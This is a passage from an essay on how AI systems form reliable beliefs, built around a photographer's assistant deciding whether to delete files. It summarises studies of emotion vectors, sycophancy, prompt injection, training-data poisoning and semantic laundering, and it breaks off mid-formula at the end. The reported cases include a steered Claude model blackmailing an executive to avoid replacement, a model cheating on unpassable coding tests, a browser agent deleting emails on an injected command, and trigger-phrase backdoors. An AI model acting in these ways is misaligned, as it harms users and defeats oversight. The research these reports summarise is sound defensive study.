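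A formal proof covers every case. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks this. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers from 1859. He had found the proof with Claude's help and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that no human could digest a proof of that size. Within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several independent checkers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

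The proof checker's kernel rejects a bad proof whether the model reasoned well, guessed or worked backwards from the conclusion. Without such a check, an impressive result is much harder to believe. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they have said they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

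A Lean certificate covers only what is in the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but they supplied a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

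In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches there. For example, the written paper states a stronger bound at one point than the corresponding Lean code proves. They don't say that the paper is wrong, and Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. Mathematicians can therefore have great confidence in the theorem but much less in the written argument for it, even though AI produced both.

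We can trust a system's reasoning much more when its conclusions can be checked against something outside the reasoning. The photographer's assistant can confirm that every file on her disk matches its copy by comparing them byte by byte. But if it reasons that she will never need the rejected shots from last year's weddings, it has no comparable way to check that before deleting them.

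## Do emotion-like states inform or distort what AI systems believe?

Fear can alert people to a danger before they have reasoned it out. Someone about to delete a folder, for example, may feel afraid, look again, and only then notice that the backup drive isn't plugged in. Emotion therefore counts as a route to knowledge, even though Goldman listed reliance on emotional attachment among bad processes for forming beliefs.

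Some philosophers treat emotion as a kind of perception. On their view, being afraid of a dog is a way of seeing that it is dangerous, and the fear is itself evidence of the danger. Ronald de Sousa described a different role for emotions in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). A person could consider endlessly many facts, and reasoning alone doesn't settle which ones deserve attention. De Sousa argued that emotions settle this by making some things stand out and prompting some questions over others. Michael Brady took a similar view in *Emotional Insight* (2013). Fear of the dog keeps your attention on it while you find out whether it is dangerous, but Brady denied that the fear itself justifies believing that it is. A good answer to why the dog is dangerous would mention its bared teeth rather than your fear.

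Brady's argument is convincing when we can see the teeth that frighten us, but less so when fear is our only information. Suppose 5% of the deletions an experienced archivist considers would destroy the only copy of something. She feels uneasy before 60% of those and before 10% of the harmless ones, but can't name what causes the feeling. When she feels uneasy, the chance that the deletion would destroy an only copy is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.095), or 24%, up from 5%. Most of the deletions that make her uneasy are harmless, but her unease is still evidence and a good reason to check.

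The same arithmetic shows when a feeling is worthless as evidence. Someone who is terrified on every flight learns nothing about the danger of this one from being terrified. The philosopher Peter Goldie raised a different problem for the view that emotions direct attention, which is that an emotion can direct it mainly to whatever supports that emotion. For example, a jealous husband notices every time his partner's train is late and forgets the times it was punctual.

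### Somatic markers and the Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Many kept their intelligence but made ruinous decisions. He proposed that good and bad outcomes leave people with bodily reactions, such as a tightening stomach, which return when they consider a similar choice and steer them before they have reasoned about it. He called these reactions somatic markers.

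Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to study such patients. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but occasional large penalties leave the player with a net loss of $250 for every ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card and have smaller penalties, for a net gain of $250 for every ten. Healthy players gradually moved to the second pair, while the patients kept returning to the first. In 1997 the team reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly more when about to choose a bad deck, and to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients showed no such increase in sweating.

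Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004 by questioning players in more detail. Those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better, so the bodily signal may not come before the knowledge. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found another problem a year later. The bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference for them. When the researchers moved the losses to the start, patients with the same kind of damage did as well as healthy people. The damage may therefore make it hard to change a first impression.

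These objections weaken the case that decisions need signals from the body. But people may still store a quick judgment about a type of situation and use it before working through the details, and a machine could do that without a body.

### Learned values in machines

In reinforcement learning, an agent can keep an estimate *V* of how well things usually turn out from a given situation. After each outcome, with a reward of *r*, it adjusts the estimate by a small fraction *α* of the error:

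*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*).

Suppose an agent often deletes folders without checking for a copy. It gains 1 in 95% of cases and loses 99 in the other 5%. If *V* starts at zero and *α* is 0.1, a single loss takes *V* to −9.9. With a small *α* and many deletions, *V* settles around −4, which was also the expected value of deleting the photographer's folder. The agent can now use *V* to recognise the deletion as bad without reasoning about backups. In longer tasks, it can use its estimate for the next situation in place of the final outcome, so the warning gradually spreads back to earlier steps.

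The quality of the estimate depends on the rewards it was learned from. If the developers rewarded freed disk space and never penalised lost pictures, *V* would settle at 1, and the agent would have learned to favour the dangerous act. Some methods of training language models fit a value estimator alongside the model and discard it afterwards, so the photographer's assistant may have no explicit estimate of this kind. Its activations could still contain something closer to an emotion.

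### Emotion concepts in a Claude model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion-like states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. In each story, a character feels the emotion but the text never names it. They then recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activations, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral dialogues. This gave them a vector, or list of numbers, for each emotion. They could then measure how strongly each vector was present in the model's activations as it processed any other text.

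In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active, although only one digit had changed and the user sounded happy. The vector responded to the danger, as fear does in a person. This holds whether or not the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does.

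Finding a vector that matches an emotion is weak evidence on its own. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran a similar test with simple word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every sentence. He averaged them over each story, ignoring word order. Given two stories about different emotions, neither of which named its emotion, this method scored the right story higher about 84% to 88% of the time. Stories about grief, for example, tend to use certain words even when they never say "grief". However, changing one digit of a Tylenol dose would barely change an average over words, and Barenholtz says his method can't account for experiments in which altering a model's activations changes its behaviour.

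Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion's vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked. In one scenario, the model plays an office assistant that learns from company emails that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without any steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the usual size of the activations raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero. Subtracting "calm" produced blackmail in 66% of runs. These runs used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

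The team also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As they went from subtracting "desperate" to adding it, at up to 10% of the usual size, the model's cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. One task required adding up 100,000 numbers faster than the programming language allows. With "desperate" added, the model noticed that the test lists followed a regular pattern and used a shortcut formula for such lists. Its program checked only ten entries before treating the whole list as regular, so it would give wrong totals for lists that broke the pattern later. The model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

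Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects didn't depend simply on whether the emotion was positive or negative. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model justified itself confidently, with few of its usual moral reservations. This is some of the best evidence that an emotion-like state can be useful, because removing it also removed a source of hesitation.

Most of these results concern actions, and a model might blackmail someone without its beliefs changing. The results for the "loving" vector bear more directly on belief. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unaltered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With "loving" added, it told the user that they might be noticing details others miss, and called the ability a gift. With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the claim more bluntly. Adding "happy" or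 "calm" also made the model agree more with users, and subtracting them made it harsher.

The evidence comes from one company's study of its own model, and developers have since released newer models. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) describes similar interventions in the open models Gemma and Llama. These changed the emotional tone of the text, but that doesn't show whether the models' beliefs changed too.

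### Training models to be warm

Developers can also change a model's emotional manner through training, and this may affect its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o itself, and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

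The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the warm versions' rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase was largest in medicine, at 8.6 points. (Ibrahim and colleagues give increases of 10 to 30 points in their abstract, well above these averages.) The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

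The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but a difference of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. When three of the models were trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, they did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

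Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, think the training itself did much of the damage, regardless of tone. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, with either warm rewrites or the original replies. Training on the original replies often did as much harm as training on the warm ones. For example, both versions of Llama lost 9 points on common misconceptions, and in arithmetic the version trained on the original replies lost 14 points, while the warm version gained 2. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the conversations and the tests. When they trained models on warm answers to questions resembling the tests, most of the losses shrank or disappeared.

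This objection is strong for small models but weaker for larger ones, because Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on their three largest models and found no general decline, while Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 7 to 8 billion weights. Cold replies aren't neutral, however, and a direct style might itself improve accuracy. The objection also doesn't account for all the evidence that warmth does harm. Even with questions resembling the tests, warm training lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and models trained to vary their tone by subject did better each time. General damage from training also doesn't obviously explain why the gap widens when a user is sad.

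### What emotional prompts do

Emotional language in a prompt can also affect a model without retraining. In 2023 Cheng Li and colleagues reported that adding phrases such as "This is very important to my career" improved models' performance. The same year, Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues reported that text designed to induce anxiety made GPT-3.5 give more prejudiced answers on a test of social bias. These results may not hold for current models.

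In the later paper *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions from six standard tests, and found that accuracy usually barely changed. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, got 94.97% of arithmetic problems right without the sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with it. Stronger wording made little further difference, and sentences by human writers had much the same effect as generated ones. Rewording the arithmetic problems lowered accuracy more than adding the emotion did. The results varied most on questions about social situations, where an emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

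These questions had fixed answers and the emotion came in a single sentence, whereas advice leaves more room for emotion to affect the response. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared six commercial models' responses to users who were about to make a decision too early. Although the facts were the same, the average score for endorsing the decision rose from 27.9 for neutral users to 41.8 for distressed ones, as judged by a non-Google model. The effect was large for two Gemini models and not significant for Claude Opus.

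Emotional remarks in a prompt can also make a model less accurate but more honest. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, an ordinary Llama model's accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes recommended crisis support instead of answering. But all six models they tested this way became less likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

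### Alarms and pressures

A state that responds to the evidence can give a useful early warning. Sofroniew and colleagues saw the "surprised" vector jump when a user mentioned a contract that wasn't attached, and the "panicked" vector activate when the model counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20. Something was wrong in both cases. But they found many of their examples by looking for the strongest activations, which can't show how often a vector activates when nothing is wrong. Without that rate, nobody can do the archivist's calculation for the model.

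Desperation about a full disk, by contrast, is no evidence about whether the photographer's pictures have a backup, because the disk is equally full either way. If her assistant was 95% confident that a copy existed, it should stay 95% confident, and the pressure to finish shouldn't push it past her 99% threshold.

The assistant should never let eagerness or desperation replace opening the backup drive, which takes a minute. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring these vectors while a model works and scrutinizing it more closely when one such as "desperate" becomes very active. They also warn that training a model not to express negative emotions might only teach it to conceal them. The photographer couldn't rely on her assistant's tone to reveal desperation, since the model that cheated on its programming task when its desperation was increased sounded composed.

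## How does relying on the word of others mislead AI systems?

The photographer's AI assistant has never been to a wedding or held a camera, so nearly everything it believes about them comes from what people or other programs wrote. Its training text came from millions of authors. It gets instructions from its developers and the photographer, reads the manual for her backup program on a web page, and receives reports from other agents. It can check a few of these claims by looking at the disk, but it has to take most of them on trust.

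### Hume, Reid and the value of a speaker's word

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that we trust testimony because we have observed that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers who follow him think that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. On his view, we may accept what someone tells us unless we have a reason to doubt it.

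The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out awkward consequences of both positions. If you need Bill to confirm that Alice tells the truth, and Carly to confirm that Bill does, you will never reach a reason that doesn't depend on someone's word. Hume's requirement also seems to deny that a three-year-old can learn from her parents, since she hasn't checked enough of what they say. Reid's view seems to let you believe an anonymous blogger simply because you know nothing against him.

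Hume's view would require a machine to check by other means how often each speaker had been right about a subject, and to keep a record of the results. A language model can't compile that record during pretraining, because it can only compare text with other text. Reid's view would require a machine to accept claims by default and be good at noticing reasons for doubt. But that default depends on speakers being disposed to tell the truth, and some people write web pages to deceive AI agents.

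The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker proposed a compromise in which adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told and young children don't. The compromise suits language models fairly well. A model in pretraining is in the child's position, but we can expect an agent that can open files and look things up to check what it is told, as an adult would.

Hume's requirement can also be put mathematically. Suppose the assistant thinks it 90% likely that a copy of the pictures exists, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the photographer says there is one. If she is right about her backups with probability *r*, whether or not a copy exists, her word multiplies the odds by *r*/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 95%, this factor is 19, so the odds become 171 to 1, or 99.4%, which meets the 99% threshold. If *r* is 80%, the factor is only 4, and the resulting 97.3% is below the threshold. If *r* is 50%, her word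 leaves the odds unchanged. The assistant therefore needs an estimate of *r*, and Hume and Reid disagree about whether it may assume a high one before it has any evidence.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them. It causes factual errors when a model gives up a right answer because a user favours a wrong one. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this in 56 open models with up to 32 billion weights. They gave each model questions with one true and one false option, kept only those on which it preferred the true option, and then added a line endorsing the false one.

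They measured a model's preference for the truth as the margin ln *P*(true) − ln *P*(false). A model that gives the true option 90% and the false one 10% has a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. If a user's remark lowers the margin by 3, to −0.8, the true option falls to 31% and the model changes its answer. Some shift is appropriate, because by the rule above, a speaker who is right 80% of the time should move a listener by ln 4, or about 1.4.

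The models often changed their answers for bad reasons. An expert's endorsement of the false answer changed 55% of their answers, but a random person's changed 46%, and a majority's changed only 21%. Users changed 47% of answers when they claimed to be very sure and 17% when they claimed to be very unsure. Offering money for the false answer changed 33%, although a bribe is not evidence. Mentioning that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer, changed fewer than 1%. Larger post-trained models usually changed fewer answers than small ones.

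A question can have the same effect as a claim. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" led ten models from 2023 to reverse an average of 46% of their classifications. When a user objected, two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) switched from right answers to wrong ones about 42% of the time, but corrected wrong answers only 12.5% to 14% of the time. By the earlier formula for second looks, such objections improve accuracy only if a model's first answers are right less than about a quarter of the time.

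Huang and Zhang (2026) studied 11 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed a question and a model's answer, added one line of objection, and asked again. They also ran each replay without the objection, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. On moral questions, a user who stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently raised GPT-5 mini's rate of switching by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion raised it by only 4.7. The challenge had more effect than the stated opinion on Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 5 gave way to neither, even on questions where its own answers varied.

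An AI system that changes its answer when a user objects may be correcting a mistake or just deferring to the user, and Huang and Zhang saw both with arithmetic questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked the problem out again. Its share of replies with written calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite objections, and about 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without calculating, and when the user stated an opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one case it announced a recalculation but showed none and gave a new wrong number. A single rate of changed answers would not separate Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's deference.

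Models are most easily swayed when they are unsure. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), when the models reasoned before answering, a user's false belief changed 56.1% of Qwen's uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's to match the user's error. So the assistant is most likely to adopt the photographer's confident mistake about her backup when it has the least information of its own.

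AI systems probably agree with users partly because people like agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, cited by De Marez and colleagues, found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred, and developers train models on such preferences. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. According to Stanford (2026), users became more convinced that they were right and preferred the agreeable AI.

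*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audit of excessive agreement, praise and apology, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Because the audit covers all three behaviours, the photographer can't use these scores to work out how often the assistant will adopt her mistakes.

### Confusing what someone believes with what is true

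To use testimony well, the assistant has to keep "she believes there is a copy" separate from "there is a copy". Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a test of this distinction in *Belief in the Machine*. They took 1,000 sentences from ten subjects, half true and half altered to be false, and turned them into 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. In one task, a user says "I believe that *X*. Do I believe that *X*?" The correct answer is always yes, even if *X* is false.

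Their final paper, published in November 2025, covered 24 models. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models (GPT-4o, from May 2024, and later) were right about false beliefs 95% of the time when the believer was someone else, such as Mary, but only 62.6% of the time when it was the user. For older models, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives a 15.5% drop in accuracy between Mary's true and false beliefs, compared with 1.6% for newer ones.

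The high scores for Mary suggest that newer models can represent a false belief, but that something about the user's own statement prompts them to correct it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested this explanation on ten open models, including Qwen 3.5. With verbs such as "believe" and "think", the models recognised users' false beliefs 48.3% of the time. Telling the models not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%. Much of the failure therefore comes from the models answering whether the belief is true instead of whether the user holds it. This is understandable, since people rarely ask others to confirm what they have just said they believe. But the models still got about 19% of answers wrong when told not to check the facts, and Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models.

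A harder test requires models to track what different people believe when some lack information. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on its strictest measure, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5 for people. An assistant that loses track of who knows what may not notice that the photographer gave her assurance before her drive failed.

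### When a document contradicts memory

Developers often give a model documents to fill gaps in its memory, but the documents can be wrong. In a 2024 test called ClashEval, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou altered facts such as drug doses in documents, then gave the documents to six models, including GPT-4o. The models adopted the false information over their own correct answers more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the error was extreme, and more often when they were unsure of their first answer. These tendencies are sensible, but they don't protect a model against a plausible error about something obscure.

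Models can also give too little weight to what people tell them. Suzgun and colleagues describe GPT-4o having trouble with a user's statement that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which was true but newer than its training data. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents mostly kept the resulting beliefs when someone argued against them.

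Always trusting documents over memory, or memory over documents, won't work. Suppose the assistant's memory is right about what "Sync" does 90% of the time, a web page is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, the probability that only the memory is right is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability that only the page is right is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. When the two disagree, the page is therefore right only 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 68% of the time. The assistant should prefer the page, but test "Sync" on a spare folder before using it on files that have no other copy.

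### Text that poses as an instruction

A web page can also contain text that looks like a command to the agent reading it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because the photographer's request and the page both reach the model as text in the same context. Markers show which part came from whom, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority, but the model still has to infer from the text whom to obey. A successful attack gives the agent a false belief about who is speaking or what its user wants.

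In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on a version of Claude that operated a web browser succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases without special defences, and 11.2% of the time with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. That November, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer defences, in a different test where the attacker adapted to the defences. The company still called this a meaningful risk. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

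Defences can also look more effective than they are. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods that adjusted to each one, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations had reported almost no successful attacks against the majority of them. As with altered pictures, a defence's error rate against one set of attacks is a poor guide to its error rate against the next.

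### False testimony in the training data

Outsiders can also influence a model before anyone uses it by publishing text that ends up in its training data. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much text this takes. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The planted text made up about 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

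This result contradicts the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. But learning to produce gibberish in response to a rare phrase is much simpler than learning to believe a falsehood. Nothing else in the training text contradicts the planted response, whereas thousands of accurate help pages would contradict a false claim about "Sync". The result also doesn't show whether the same number would suffice for the much larger models of 2026, or whether post-training would remove the effect.

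Another 2025 study, by Daniel Alber and colleagues, is closer to the question of belief. They replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as an unaltered model on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

### Semantic laundering

AI systems are sometimes misled by their own claims. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, use "semantic laundering" for what happens when a poorly supported claim passes through a trusted interface, such as a tool, and the system then treats it as well supported, even though no one has made a new observation or applied a proven rule of inference.

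Suppose the assistant is 90% confident that the pictures have a copy, and calls a tool named "backup_checker". Without opening the drive, the tool passes the assistant's own summary to a second language model, which replies "Verified: the pictures are backed up." The software adds this reply to the context under the same label as a disk listing. If the assistant treats it as an independent report that is right 95% of the time, its confidence rises to 99.4% and it deletes the folder. But if the second model would have approved that summary whether or not a copy existed, its reply is not evidence of a copy. The assistant should have stayed at 90%, where deleting has an expected value of −9.

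Romanchuk and Bondar claim that such circular support is inevitable if a system treats statements from agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets model-generated statements affect how firmly it asserts a claim. They think a better model wouldn't help, because its output would still be a statement, not an observation. They propose labelling each tool as an observer (such as a sensor or database query), a computation (such as sorting), or a generator (such as a language model), so that a generator's output could never count as an observation.

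The argument identifies a real fault in software that gives a guess and a disk reading the same label, but the theorem establishes less than its name, "Inevitable Self-Licensing", suggests. It shows that one generated claim can influence the system's confidence in another, which is harmful only if the system gives the first claim more weight than its accuracy warrants. A second model that had read a different manual could supply real information, as a human expert can without being a sensor. Romanchuk and Bondar would always rate that model's claims as weak, however good its record, whereas a reliabilist would want to know the record. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data on how often laundering misleads agents.

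Their labels can also miss that a stored claim began as a guess. Their scheme counts a database as an observer, but if the assistant saved an unchecked "backup complete" there, a query only returns the assistant's old guess. The label therefore has to trace each claim to its origin, not just to the last tool that delivered it.

### Keeping track of who said what

The note "the photographer said on 3 May that the blue drive holds a copy" is more useful than "the blue drive holds a copy", because the assistant can use it to work out whom to ask and what to reconsider if she turns out to have confused two drives. But such records take up space in the context, and summaries can omit them. Sources are also hard to track once a model has combined ten of them into one paragraph, and a model's weights don't reliably record where a fact came from.

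Software can enforce some of this tracking. In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. The surrounding software records where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that its rules forbid for data from that source. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee covers only what untrusted text can make the agent do, so a false sentence on a web page can still end up in the agent's report.

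Ranking sources helps as long as developers don't confuse authority with accuracy. The photographer has the right to decide what happens to her pictures, so her instructions should outrank a web page's. But she doesn't necessarily know whether last night's backup worked, and a log may be better evidence of that. Developers could rank sources by their past accuracy on each subject, as Hume would want, but someone would have to check enough claims to build that record. A source with no record would start at a disadvantage even if it were excellent, and attackers would have more reason to compromise the top-ranked sources.

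Asking for confirmation helps only if the second source could have disagreed. If the photographer's partner has looked at the drive himself and is also right 95% of the time, his word multiplies the odds by another 19. If he is repeating what she told him, his word adds nothing. Similarly, five websites that copied one press release count as one source. Models that share errors raise the same problem, which the next section covers. Confirmation also takes time, and an agent that asked for it before every step would leave the photographer doing most of the work.

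An assistant that trusts users too little can also destroy pictures. Suppose the assistant has checked the drive and is 99.5% confident that a copy exists, but the photographer says the drive failed this morning. Even if she is right about such things only 80% of the time, her warning divides the odds by 4, from 199 to 1 down to about 50 to 1. The assistant should then be only 98% confident, which is below the threshold. An assistant that had learned to keep its beliefs whenever a user contradicted it would delete the folder anyway.

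## Can several fallible routes together give reliable beliefs?

The photographer's assistant can look at the backup drive, read its old notes, reason from the backup program's settings and ask the photographer. Each route can give a wrong answer, but perhaps not all at once. Suppose three routes are each right 90% of the time about whether a copy exists, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.9³, or 72.9%, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. With five such routes, it would be right 99.1% of the time, which just meets the photographer's 99% threshold for deleting her pictures.

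### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

The French mathematician Condorcet proved a general version of this in 1785. He assumed that voters err independently and that each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). The majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty as the group grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse.

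The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know whether engineers could build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes malfunction. In lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed building three copies of the machine, giving them all the same input, and feeding their outputs into a part that passes on the majority. If each copy errs with probability *η*, at least two of them err with probability 3*η*² − 2*η*³. The part that takes the majority can also malfunction, with probability *ε*. The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and this part works, or if the majority is right and this part fails, which gives an error rate of

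*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

If *η* is 10% and *ε* is 1%, the error rate falls to 3.7%. Tripling the new machine again brings the rate to 1.4%, and further tripling takes it towards 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last part fails that often whatever the others do. If the parts fail at least one time in six, repeated tripling raises the error rate towards 50% and the output becomes worthless. Von Neumann got round the 1% limit by sending each message along a large bundle of wires and taking the value that most of them carried.

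When routes produce estimates instead of yes-or-no answers, engineers usually combine them by sensor fusion, weighting each source by its precision. A source's precision is one divided by its variance, which is its average squared error if it is unbiased. Suppose a car's lidar measures a cyclist's distance as 20 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, and its camera measures it as 23 metres with a typical error of 2 metres. Their precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the combined estimate is (1 × 20 + 0.25 × 23)/1.25, or 20.6 metres. If the errors are independent, the precisions add, so the new variance is 1/1.25 and the typical error is about 0.9 metres, which is smaller than the lidar's error alone.

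Developers can apply a similar rule to language models. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), one way of combining three models' marks gave more weight to the models that had been more accurate on earlier work from the same institution. (A model's own confidence could also serve as a weight, if it were informative, which the next section examines.)

### What a shared cause does to a majority

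All these results depend on errors being independent. Von Neumann admitted that dependent malfunctions were a good deal more realistic, but he assumed independence because it was simpler. Suppose the photographer's backup program has a fault that makes it create empty folders and report success. The assistant sees the folders and reads "backup succeeded" in its notes, and the photographer, who has seen the same message, tells it that all is well. The three routes agree on a false belief because they all depend on the faulty program.

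Suppose a shared cause like this misleads all three routes in 5% of cases. Each route is still right 90% of the time overall, so in the remaining cases it is right 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%, of the time. If errors in those cases are independent, the majority is right in about 99.2% of them, which is 0.95 × 99.2%, or about 94.2%, of all cases. Adding more such routes can bring the 99.2% closer to 100%, but the total can't exceed 95%, so it would still fall short of the photographer's threshold.

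Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a general form of this limit. As a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Even an infinitely large jury might be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how much doubt counts as reasonable.

Averages have a similar limit. Let *n* estimates each have an error variance of *s*², and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The sum of the errors has a variance of *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

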